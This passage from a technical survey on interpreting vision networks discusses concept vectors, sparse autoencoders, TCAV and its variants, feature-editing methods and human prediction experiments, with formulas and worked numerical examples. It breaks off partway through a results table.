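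Because each concept has a vector, one can also measure how similar two concepts are within the network. In segmentation at conv5, the closest vector to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81. In classification it was "muzzle", with 0.73, followed by "paw". The training images may explain this difference. Training the segmentation vector never required distinguishing dogs from cats in separate photographs, while in classification a muzzle could serve as a sign that a dog was present.

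Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted concept vectors. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky", with a cosine similarity of 0.17. That similarity is unremarkable, because the closest of 682 random directions in a 256-dimensional space would typically reach about 0.19. The match with "sky" is more interesting because it is the expected answer, but a few examples cannot show how often such sums work.

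### Ordinary images instead of the best ones

Descriptions of filters are usually based on the images that activate them most. Fong and Vedaldi object that this practice favours filters that are easy to interpret and doesn't show how a filter usually behaves. They calculated a separate IoU for each image that contained a concept. With the best single filter for "dog" or "train", many of these images had an IoU of exactly zero, often because no activation in the image reached the threshold.

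An IoU computed over the whole collection can hide this. Suppose ten photographs each contain a dog of 100 pixels. One filter marks 80 dog pixels in each of three photographs and none in the other seven, while another marks 24 in each of the ten. If neither marks any pixels outside the dogs, both have an IoU of 0.24, because each marks 240 of the 1,000 dog pixels. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would probably prefer the first filter, although it misses seven of the ten dogs.

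Fong and Vedaldi propose showing examples from the whole range of scores. For "dog" and "airplane", a program ranked the images with non-zero scores and picked one at each tenth of the ranking. The filter combination's masks marked the concept in most of these images, even those ranked near the bottom. The best single filter's masks became interpretable only in the higher deciles. This comparison favours the single filter, because it leaves out images that scored zero.

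Part of the combination's advantage comes from the threshold. The grid in AlexNet's conv5 is 13 by 13, so each filter has 169 activations per image. If only 0.5 per cent of activations pass the threshold, an average filter has 0.8 above it per image, and must often have none. All 256 filters together have about 216, so the combination can use many more activations than a single filter can. A filter with no activation above the threshold may still respond weakly to the dog. The experiment shows that strong activations of one filter are an unreliable sign of the concept, but it doesn't show that the filter doesn't respond to the concept in images where it has no strong activations.

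A neuron's weaker activations can have their own labels. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, group a neuron's activations into several ranges and look for a logical formula of concepts, such as "cat or dog", for each range. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a test that masked one range of activations at a time in the last layer before the classifier. If the network used only the highest activations, masking those should change its predictions more than masking lower ones. The results suggested that networks use the whole range, although some activations seemed unspecialised and less important.

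This matters more for activation maximisation than for photographs, because an optimised image shows only what activates a filter at or beyond the top of its range. It can't show what a moderate activation means, or how often the filter stays inactive when its supposed concept is present.

### Directions learned without labels

Net2Vec can only find directions for concepts that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions in the activations alone, and researchers name them afterwards. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs on the activations of two large vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. If $v$ is the list of activations for one patch of an image, their SAE calculates

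$$f(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}} f(v) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step converts the activations into a longer list, $f(v)$, with one value per SAE feature. The second multiplies each value by that feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to reconstruct the original activations. One of their SAEs had 24,576 features, 32 times the number of activations in $v$. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants $b$ to minimise

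$$\|v - \hat{v}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(v)\|_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, so the SAE tends to describe each patch with only a few features.

The earlier example of a layer with two units shows why this can recover concepts. The direction for "cat" was (0.5, 0.87), and the direction for "car" was (0.5, −0.87). An SAE with a feature along the "cat" direction can describe a picture of a cat with a single value of 1. An SAE with features along the layer's axes would need the values 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. Both descriptions are exact, so the penalty favours the first because its total is smaller.

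For a picture with both a cat and a car, the activations are (1, 0). Using one feature for the cat and another for the car gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while using a single feature along the first axis gives a penalty of 1. The SAE is therefore more likely to separate cats from cars if they seldom appear together, so the features it learns depend on the training images as well as the network.

An SAE can have thousands of features, too many to inspect by hand. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, propose an automatic score for how far a feature, or an ordinary neuron, sticks to one concept. They run a large set of images through the network, rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and use a separate vision model to measure how similar the images are. If $\tilde{a}_n$ is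 the rescaled activation for image $n$ and $s_{nm}$ the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$, the monosemanticity score is the weighted average

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. With that formula, a feature active on few images could never score near 1. The best features do score near 1, so the reported scores presumably come from the weighted average that the text describes.

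Suppose a feature has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 for two photographs of parrots and 0.5 for a photograph of a telephone. The parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the telephone photograph has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the score is about 0.48. If the telephone's activation falls to 0.1, the score rises to 0.75.

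Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgements. In each of 1,000 questions, they showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two neurons or SAE features and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score in 79.0 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement was 55.7 per cent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1. For the largest differences, agreement is reported as 93.5 per cent in the main text and 100 per cent in the appendix.

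The questions covered small and large differences in score about equally, although large ones are rare in practice. With the usual setting of about 20 active features per image, the average score of SAE features never exceeded 0.23, so two features chosen at random would often have similar scores, and people would agree less often. The participants also saw only the most activating images, to which Fong and Vedaldi's objection applies.

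In CLIP, the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the type of SAE, whereas even the best ordinary neurons scored 0.01. This gap partly reflects how the score treats neurons that are always at least partly active. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 for ten photographs of parrots and 0.5 for 990 unrelated images. The pairs of parrots carry less than 0.1% of the total weight, so the score is almost the same as for random pairs of images. If an SAE feature responds to the same parrots but gives 0 for everything else, its score depends only on the parrots, even though its ten most activating images are the same as the neuron's.

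The result also depends on which model measures similarity. With CLIP instead of DINOv2, neurons scored about 0.48 on average and SAE features in the last layer scored between 0.54 and 0.62. The SAE features still scored higher, but the difference looks much smaller than with DINOv2.

Higher scores can also come with a worse reconstruction, so the clearest features may leave out much of what the layer represents. When the SAE could use only one feature per image, the average score was 0.37, but the SAE reproduced 31 per cent of the variation in the activations. With 50 features per image, it reproduced 75 per cent, but the average score fell to 0.07.

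Looking at the most activating images can also correct a mistake about what a feature represents. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They looked for a similar feature in DINOv2 and found one that responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. A small set of test pictures chosen to match a hypothesis can mislead as easily as a set of the most activating images.

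### Visualising SAE features in a diffusion model

SAE features can be targets for activation maximisation, as in the comparison of EnergyDPS with MACO. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, tried this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using an existing SAE for one of its layers. Unlike a classifier, a diffusion model processes an image many times while removing noise, and a feature may respond to different things at different stages. They therefore found up to three stages at which each feature was most often among the strongest, and made separate images for each stage.

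Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, $z$, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The search changes $z$ directly. In one version of the method, it mixes in fresh noise at every step:

$$z_{\text{noise}} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ sets its amount to match the model's usual input at stage $t$. Without this noise, the model would receive a clean image at a stage where it normally receives a noisy one. The noise helped some images and harmed others, so both versions were tried.

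The starting image mattered more. Searches that started from random noise produced only high-frequency patterns, for both SAE features and raw channels. Szokalski and Modrzejewski instead started from a picture that the diffusion model generated while they strengthened the chosen feature. This raises the same doubt as other images made with a strong prior, because the content might come from the starting picture.

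For SAE feature 9984, this seems unlikely. Its optimised images showed delicate strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, while pictures made only by strengthening the feature had no consistent diagonal structure. The dataset images that activated it most showed different objects and textures but shared the same diagonal composition. This was hard to notice from the dataset images alone, but the optimised images suggested it.

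Other images explained little. Feature 10331 produced human figures at two of its three stages, but at the third the images were plain and resembled the starting picture. Feature 10 gave soft reddish tones in one test and abstract patterns in another. The image for Feature 14 looked like a muddy crowd at first, then like cables when the search used stronger random transformations. The cables matched the dataset examples, but someone without those examples would have had little reason to prefer one picture to the other.

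Szokalski and Modrzejewski found the images for raw channels less coherent. Channel 1214 produced butterfly shapes at one stage and noise at the other two. Channel 25 produced a mix of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and its dataset examples all showed animals, including dogs, cats and bears. They describe channel 25 as polysemantic, but it might simply respond to animals, much as filter 66 responds to the bodies of farm animals.

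The comparison is only tentative evidence in favour of SAE features. It covers one layer and relies on judgements made by eye. Different settings were also chosen for each kind of target because they gave better-looking pictures, so the settings may explain part of the difference.

### Concepts that the network contains but may not use

If a linear classifier can detect a concept from a layer's activations in new images, those activations contain information about the concept, but later layers may not use it. Suppose a layer has two channels, one for stripes and one for grass, and the "zebra" score is four times the first channel's activation. A classifier could detect grass perfectly from the second channel, but removing that channel would not change the "zebra" score.

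Even a concept vector's name can be misleading. In Net2Vec's classification task, the vector for "bedroom" had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the vector for "headboard" and 0.85 with the one for "bed". Photographs of bedrooms usually contain beds, so it is hard to tell from the labels whether a vector represents the room or its furniture. Telling them apart would require pictures of bedrooms without beds and of beds outside bedrooms.

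To test whether the output depended on an SAE feature that responded to blue feathers, Stevens and colleagues reduced the feature's value for a photograph of a blue jay. They then rebuilt the activations and added back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors would not affect the result. The predicted species changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

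## Testing whether the output depends on a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known test of whether a classifier uses a concept, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The test leaves the network unchanged. A user supplies pictures of a concept, and the method calculates how a class score would respond to a tiny step towards that concept in activation space.

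### From example pictures to a score

For the concept "striped", a linear classifier learns to separate one layer's activations for photographs of striped things from those for random photographs. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space, pointing to the striped side. The pictures need not come from the network's training data. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

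Net2Vec gives each channel one weight, but Kim and colleagues' CAV has a separate weight for each position in each channel. The CAV can therefore weight stripes on the left of the image differently from stripes on the right.

Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$ for image $x$, let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network up to the score for class $k$, and let $v$ be the CAV. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is

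$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

Suppose the layer has two axes and the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the "zebra" score for one photograph is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the score. If the gradient is (4, −3), the sensitivity is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, and the score does not change along the CAV.

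In the second case, activation maximisation could still turn the CAV into a clear picture of stripes. The picture depends on the CAV and on the layers up to the chosen one, while the gradient depends on the layers after it. Changing the later layers could therefore change the gradient from (2, −1) to (4, −3) without changing the picture.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's photographs with a positive sensitivity:

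$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of photographs of class $k$. If four photographs of zebras have the gradients (2, −1), (3, −1), (4, −3) and (1, −2), the sensitivities are 0.4, 1, 0 and −1, and the score is 0.5. It counts 0.4 the same as 1, and 0 the same as −1.

Any set of pictures, even a random set, produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random photographs. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This test removed some misleading results, such as a high score for the concept "dotted" on the zebra class in one layer of GoogLeNet.

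With 500 runs, the test can pass on a very small difference from 0.5. An average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a t-value of about 4.5, which passes easily. Because the runs reuse the same concept pictures, the test also cannot show whether another set of striped photographs would give a different answer. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that compares the scores with those of random vectors, which is safer if irrelevant directions do not score exactly 0.5.

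In GoogLeNet and Inception V3, a later network, many results matched common sense, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines. Others suggested bias, such as the high score of "female" for the class "apron". For "dumbbell", the concept "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested, which is consistent with the arms in the *Inceptionism* pictures. This result does not measure how many dumbbells the network would miss if nobody were holding them.

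Many of these scores are relative, meaning that Kim and colleagues trained the classifier to separate a concept from related concepts, such as striped textures from dotted and meshed ones, instead of from random photographs. Suppose a step towards stripes raises the "zebra" score by 3 and a step towards dots raises it by 2. A step from stripes towards dots then lowers the score by 1, so "dotted" could get a relative TCAV score of 0 even though a step towards dots alone raises the "zebra" score.

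### Pictures of CAVs and an experiment with a known answer

Kim and colleagues checked their CAVs in two ways that did not use the class scores. First, they sorted photographs by how closely the activations matched a CAV. Among pictures of stripes, the ones closest to the CAV for "CEO" were pinstripes. Second, they ran activation maximisation on CAVs in every layer of GoogLeNet, starting from a random image, and compared the resulting pictures with the intended concepts. The pictures for "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky" seemed to match their concepts.

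Both checks test what the CAV represents and rely on a person who already knows the right answer. A viewer who expects a husky may overlook the snow around it.

The main evidence for the TCAV score itself comes from an experiment with captions. Kim and colleagues wrote a word at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks to classify them. In one training set the word always matched the class, while in the others they replaced some captions with random words. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested each network on pictures without captions. They also trained one CAV on the pictures of each class and another on the captions, after shuffling the pixels in the rest of the image.

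For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture were both high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the training captions became less reliable. Saliency maps were a worse guide. When 50 people looked at maps from two of the networks, they picked the more important concept 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

This is good evidence because it compares the results with the networks' behaviour rather than with someone's expectations. But accuracy without captions shows only that a network can classify from the picture alone. The network could still change its answer if a cab were captioned "cucumber", which the experiment did not test. The experiment also covered only four small classification problems, where the two concepts were easy to tell apart.

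The right answer was less clear when TCAV was applied to photographs of the retina. The network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. It often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2 had a fairly high TCAV score for level 1. Kim and colleagues see these two facts as consistent. However, a positive sensitivity means that signs of the aneurysm raise the network's score for level 1, which by itself would make the mistake less likely. Explaining the mistake would require showing that they raise the score for level 2 by more, but the TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the effect.

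### Distracting signals and pattern-CAVs

The direction that best lets a classifier separate two sets of pictures can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first channel and nothing to the second, while an unrelated signal, such as the photograph's brightness, adds the same varying amount to both. Subtracting the second channel from the first cancels the brightness and leaves only the concept, so a good classifier learns weights proportional to (1, −1). Its CAV is (0.71, −0.71), although the concept moves the activations along (1, 0).

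Now suppose the class score falls by 1 for each unit increase in the second channel and does not depend on the first, so its gradient is (0, −1). Adding the concept does not change the score, but the sensitivity along the classifier's CAV is 0.71. If this holds for every photograph, the TCAV score is 1 even though the concept does not affect the class score.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a different vector, the pattern-CAV. For concepts that are either present or absent, it is the difference between two averages:

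$$v_{\text{pat}} \propto \bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-}$$

where $\bar{a}^{+}$ is the average activation for pictures with the concept and $\bar{a}^{-}$ the average for pictures without it. In the example, the brightness averages out and the difference is (1, 0), as it should be. Pahde and colleagues tried a similar case with a concept that had no effect on the output. As they rotated the distracting signal, the sensitivity along the classifier's CAV changed, while the sensitivity along the pattern-CAV stayed at zero.

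They also tested real networks on images to which they had added the concept, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin. They calculated the true direction by comparing activations for the same image with and without the timestamp. The pattern-CAV was closer to this direction than the classifier's CAV in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16. The classifier's CAV was better at detecting the concept, so they still recommend it for tasks where only detection matters.

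The test of the TCAV score used generated images of cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the wings. All other parts were random, so a network had to use the defining part to classify a bird. The measure was the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5. Pattern-CAVs reached the maximum distance in all three networks, while classifier CAVs fell short in two. A score of 0 is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1, so this measure would not penalise a CAV with the wrong sign. Every concept in the test mattered, so the test could not reveal false alarms, the problem in the two-dimensional example.

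Averaging removes a distracting signal only if the signal is unrelated to the concept. If 80 per cent of horse pictures contain grass but only 20 per cent of other pictures do, the difference between the averages is the direction for "horse" plus 0.6 times the direction for "grass".

### Whether pictures expose a misaligned CAV

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied accompanying features of this kind in *Probing the Probes*. They trained CAVs for 148 kinds of object in a late layer of ResNet50, using 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not. For "horse", they then collected pictures without horses that the CAV's classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to separate these from other pictures without horses. Across all the concepts, classifiers trained this way, without any examples of the object, detected it with an average accuracy of 74 per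 cent, compared with 81 per cent for the normal ones.

High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a CAV represents its concept. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.62, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take as a sign that normal CAVs also rely heavily on accompanying features. This figure is harder to interpret, because the second classifier was trained on pictures selected by the first, which made some similarity inevitable. Also, a picture the first classifier mislabels as a horse may show a cow, so the second could learn about legs and hides as well as grass.

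To see what the vectors represented, they used activation maximisation with the transformations from the 2017 method. The picture for the "car" CAV contained vegetation and pieces of road, and so did the picture for the deliberately misaligned one. They then subtracted from the normal CAV the part that lay along the misaligned one:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot v_{\text{fp}})\, v_{\text{fp}}$$

The vegetation and road became much less prominent. Similarly, images for boats contained water, and images for horses contained grass or hay. Here the images exposed misalignment in CAVs that would have passed an accuracy check.

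Maps of the image regions that contributed to the "building" CAV's output often highlighted the upper corners of photographs, perhaps because a patch of sky helps the network identify a scene as outdoors. The pictures optimised to maximise the CAV's response did not show this clearly. Maximisation may not add a little sky in one corner if walls and windows raise the response more. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend using several kinds of visualisation.

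They also measured alignment quantitatively. For one measure, they replaced the background of each test picture with a random one, so that roads no longer helped to identify cars. Another measure is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that falls on the object. Besides classifier and pattern-CAVs, they tested segmentation CAVs, which learn to mark the object's region much as Net2Vec does. The table gives percentages, and guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

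| Type of CAV | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Pattern | 80.4 | 53.5 | 14.3 |
| Segmentation | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Classifier, one weight per channel | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 |
| Pattern, one weight per channel | 82.3 | 53.9 | 15.5 |
| Segmentation, one weight per channel | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |

Pattern-CAVs rank last on both measures of alignment, even though Pahde and colleagues found them closer to the true direction. The results are compatible because a timestamp added to a photograph is unrelated to the scenery, while a car usually appears with a road. Part of the drop with random backgrounds may also come from the editing, since ResNet50's training data probably included few objects pasted onto unrelated scenes.

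Another measure is how little the response along the CAV changes, relative to the total change in activations, when one flips the picture, removes its colour or adds noise. Scores were mostly above 0.95, but a random direction would score above 0.99, because in a space with tens of thousands of axes it is almost at right angles to any particular change.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues write that the optimised pictures had features closely related to the target concepts, which suggested some alignment. But the same classifiers did little better than guessing when the backgrounds were random. This matters for Kim's visual check, because a picture can show a recognisable car even if the CAV responds mostly to streets. Unexpected content in such a picture is therefore more informative than expected content.

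The effect on TCAV scores was milder. With "dog" as the concept, a step along any type of CAV raised the output for dog breeds in about 70 per cent of cases and for most other classes in about 50 per cent. These shares are over pictures of dogs, whereas Kim and colleagues use pictures of each class. Scores differed between types of CAV mainly by a small constant shift across all classes. An irrelevant concept can therefore score slightly above or below 0.5, contrary to the assumption behind Kim's t-test.

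### Differences between layers and positions

A CAV belongs to one layer, but people usually want to know about the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding one to the earlier layer has the same effect as adding the other to the later layer, for every image. If $f$ converts the activations $a_1$ of the earlier layer into the activations $a_2$ of the later one, this means

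$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

A single ReLU can prevent any one vector in a later layer from matching the effect of a CAV in an earlier layer. Suppose the later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2)$ from a single activation $a$, and adding the CAV in the earlier layer increases $a$ by 1. If $a$ is 0, it becomes 1 and the output stays at 0. If $a$ is 3, it becomes 4 and the output rises from 1 to 2. A matching vector in the later layer would have to add 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

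TCAV scores can differ between layers even when they are calculated correctly. In Kim's results, stripes influenced the "zebra" score in earlier layers, while the association between ping-pong balls and a particular race grew stronger in layers closer to the output. Classifiers generally separate concepts more easily in later layers, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers where "dog" did not stand out for dog breeds at all. Choosing the layer with the most accurate classifier may therefore give a worse answer about whether the output depends on the concept. Nicolson and colleagues recommend training CAVs in several layers and reporting all of them.

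A CAV can be entangled with a second concept, so that the vector for "striped" also responds to "red". The TCAV score then includes the effect of both. In one paper's tests on a skin cancer classifier, this entanglement made the results impossible to interpret, and the choice of pictures without the concept could greatly change a CAV's meaning. The paper suggests comparing the CAVs of related concepts and checking that the similarities make sense.

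Third, a CAV can depend on position. If all the example pictures have stripes on the right, the CAV may represent "stripes on the right". This can be useful for training separate CAVs for the left and the right and testing whether the class output is equally sensitive to both. If a CAV has a weight for every position, activation maximisation should also place the pattern where the weights are largest, whereas the usual sum over all positions would hide the difference.

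### Noise in the TCAV score

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it is unstable when they are close to zero. Suppose every photograph of a class has the gradient (4, −3). One batch of random photographs might give the CAV (0.61, 0.79) and another (0.59, 0.81). The sensitivity is 0.07 with the first CAV and −0.07 with the second, so the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0.

Using more example pictures makes the CAV more precise, but it does not necessarily make the sign of the sensitivity more consistent. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, model the sensitivity for one image as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of example pictures. The probability of a positive sign is then $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If $\mu$ is zero, this probability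 is one half for any $N$.

Their method, α-TCAV, replaces the sign with a smooth function. In the version for a whole class of $m$ images, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left( \kappa \, \frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i} \right)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity for image $i$ across repeated CAVs, and $\kappa$ sets how sharp the function is. If $\tau_i$ is 0.07 and $\kappa$ is 1, the two sensitivities in the example give scores of 0.84 and 0.16 instead of 1 and 0. With $\kappa = 1$, one can read each term as the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A smaller $\kappa$ reproduces the average result of the usual remedy, which divides the pictures into $s$ batches, trains a CAV on each and averages the TCAV scores. For five batches, the matching value is 0.5.

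For one image and a concept with no effect, the formulas give a variance of 0.25 for the ordinary score and 0.05 for the average of five batches. For α-TCAV, the variance is about 0.03 with $\kappa = 0.5$ and 0.08 with $\kappa = 1$. None of these values falls as $N$ grows, so α-TCAV makes a wrong verdict less extreme but does not make the score converge to 0.5.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 repeated CAVs in each setting. The version matched to five batches had the lowest variance, and the ordinary score had the highest. But the ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the method offers little benefit to a user who only wants to know which concept matters most.

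The experiment also separated noise from confounding. An attribute such as a wing colour is more common in some species, so its CAV may partly represent those species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore built a second reference vector by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. The two references often disagreed about the share of images with a positive sensitivity. For some smoothed scores, the error relative to the second reference rose slightly with more pictures, because the CAV moved closer to a confounded direction.

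Dividing by $\tau_i$ also means that a sensitivity of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0001 gets a score of almost 1. α-TCAV thus measures confidence that the effect is positive, and its scores indicate the size of the effect even less well than the raw sensitivities do.

### From small steps to changes in behaviour

Even with an exact CAV and a noiseless gradient, TCAV would measure only the effect of an infinitesimal change in the concept. Suppose the "zebra" score rises by 2 for each unit of a stripe feature until the feature reaches 3, then stays flat. A photograph with a feature value of 5 has a score of 6 and a gradient of zero. If all zebra photographs have this value, the TCAV score is 0, even though removing the stripes would lower every "zebra" score from 6 to 0. If the score instead rises by 0.01 per unit without limit, the TCAV score is 1, but removing the stripes lowers the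 "zebra" score by only 0.05 and would hardly ever change a label.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the network substantially and recording what it does. Pahde and colleagues did this with classifiers that had learned to associate a timestamp with melanoma. They continued training with a penalty on the squared sensitivity to the timestamp's CAV, which discourages the network from using that direction. When they then added the timestamp to every test picture, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 54 to 73 per cent with a pattern-CAV, but only to 59 per cent with a common type of classifier CAV. The pattern-CAV thus captured more of what had misled the network. The repair also lowered accuracy on pictures without timestamps, from 84 to 76 per cent.

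*SALVE* combines activation maximisation with a direct edit of the weights. Its author trained an SAE on the 512 averaged activations that feed the class scores of a ResNet-18 with ten classes. The optimised picture for one feature clearly looked like a golf ball. To suppress a feature, the method rescales the weight $w_{ij}$ from channel $j$ to class $i$:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} \cdot \max(0, \, 1 - \alpha |c_j|)$$

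where $c_j$ is the feature's coordinate for channel $j$ and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. A plus sign in place of the minus enhances the feature.

Suppose a class has weights of 3 and −1 on two channels, an image gives activations of 2 and 1, and the feature's coordinates are 0.8 and 0.1. The class score starts at 6 − 1 = 5 and falls by 4.7 for each unit increase in $\alpha$, so it is 4.53 at $\alpha = 0.1$. If the next-highest class keeps a score of 2, the label changes at $\alpha \approx 0.64$. The original class's score reaches zero at $\alpha \approx 1.06$.

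In the experiment, suppressing the "church" feature reduced the accuracy for churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. When a picture contained both a church and a golf ball, suppressing the feature changed the answer from "church" to "golf ball". Accuracy stayed level under weak edits and dropped sharply under stronger ones, so a test that used only weak edits would have shown no change in behaviour.

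*SALVE* measures how much a class relies on a feature by the edit strength at which the class score reaches zero. Zero is an arbitrary threshold, because only the differences between class scores affect the label. The strength at which half the images of a class get the wrong label is closer to what a user cares about. The two strengths were similar for ResNet-18 but differed more for a ViT.

A "tower" feature is the most useful case for interpreting visualisations. Its top images included churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but left accuracy for churches largely unchanged, probably because the network can also recognise churches from other evidence, such as stained glass. A picture of a tower would therefore describe what the feature responds to, but the "church" label depends little on the feature.

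The edit's scaling factor depends only on the channel, so the edit weakens that channel for every class and every feature that shares it. In a network with 100 classes, side effects on other classes were larger, though still limited. If accuracy on a class falls, the class depends on this group of channels, but the fall can be attributed to the feature alone only if the side effects are small.

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) intervene in models that combine a vision network with a language model. They give the model a plain white image, add the direction of one SAE feature to the vision network's activations at every position, and ask the language model what it sees. They use its answer as the explanation of the feature. Random vectors of the same length gave much worse explanations, so the answers did not come from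 the prompt alone.

In the standard method, a language model describes the images that activate a feature most. For one feature, this gave a bird on a branch among blossoms, while steering with a blank image gave a dense cluster of thin branches with small berries. The blank image contains no bird to distract the language model. Among the 300 features for which the two methods differed most, descriptions based on top images overlaid with heat maps named an animal instead of a background 125 times. Covering the inactive parts of the images reduced this to 23, so much of the problem comes from how the images are presented.

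Ferrando and colleagues scored each explanation by generating an image from it and measuring how often that image activated the feature more than a random photograph did. In Gemma 3, this happened 68 per cent of the time for explanations from steering and 79 per cent for those from top images with heat maps. Adding the feature's direction while the model processed the top images gave the best result, 84 per cent. But this score measures what activates the feature, while steering explanations describe its effect on the language model's output. If a feature responds to branches but makes the model talk about berries, an explanation that correctly describes this effect would score poorly.

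The experiment changes the activations and measures the words that follow, so it establishes that the feature affects the output. However, it tests this only in an unusual situation, with a single feature spread evenly over an empty picture at a strength chosen to give good explanations. It does not test whether the model's description of an actual photograph depends on the feature. One could test that by removing the feature from the photograph, as Stevens and colleagues did with the blue jay.

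## Experiments in which people predict activations

Researchers test whether pictures of a feature help people understand a network by showing them pictures made for one unit and asking them to predict how the unit will respond to new images. Removing a feature from the network's activations can show whether the output depends on it, but not whether a picture of it aids understanding.

### Choosing between two photographs

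In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what was, as far as they knew, the first such experiment on channels inside a network. Earlier studies had tested explanations of final decisions.

Each question concerned one channel of GoogLeNet. In the main version of the task, the participant saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. Between the two sets were two photographs, one of which also activated the channel strongly. The participant had to pick that photograph and then learned whether the choice was right. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

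Some questions came with synthetic reference images, made with the 2017 method, its published settings and its diversity term. Others came with ImageNet photographs. Borowski's team intended the photographs as a simple baseline, but they worked better than the synthetic images. In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks answered questions on 45 channels. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without any references, they did little better than guessing. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs, and more often very confident.

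The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and varied the number of references. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later repeated the main version of the task online with 260 people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Experiment and references | Synthetic | Natural |
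|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 82 | 92 |
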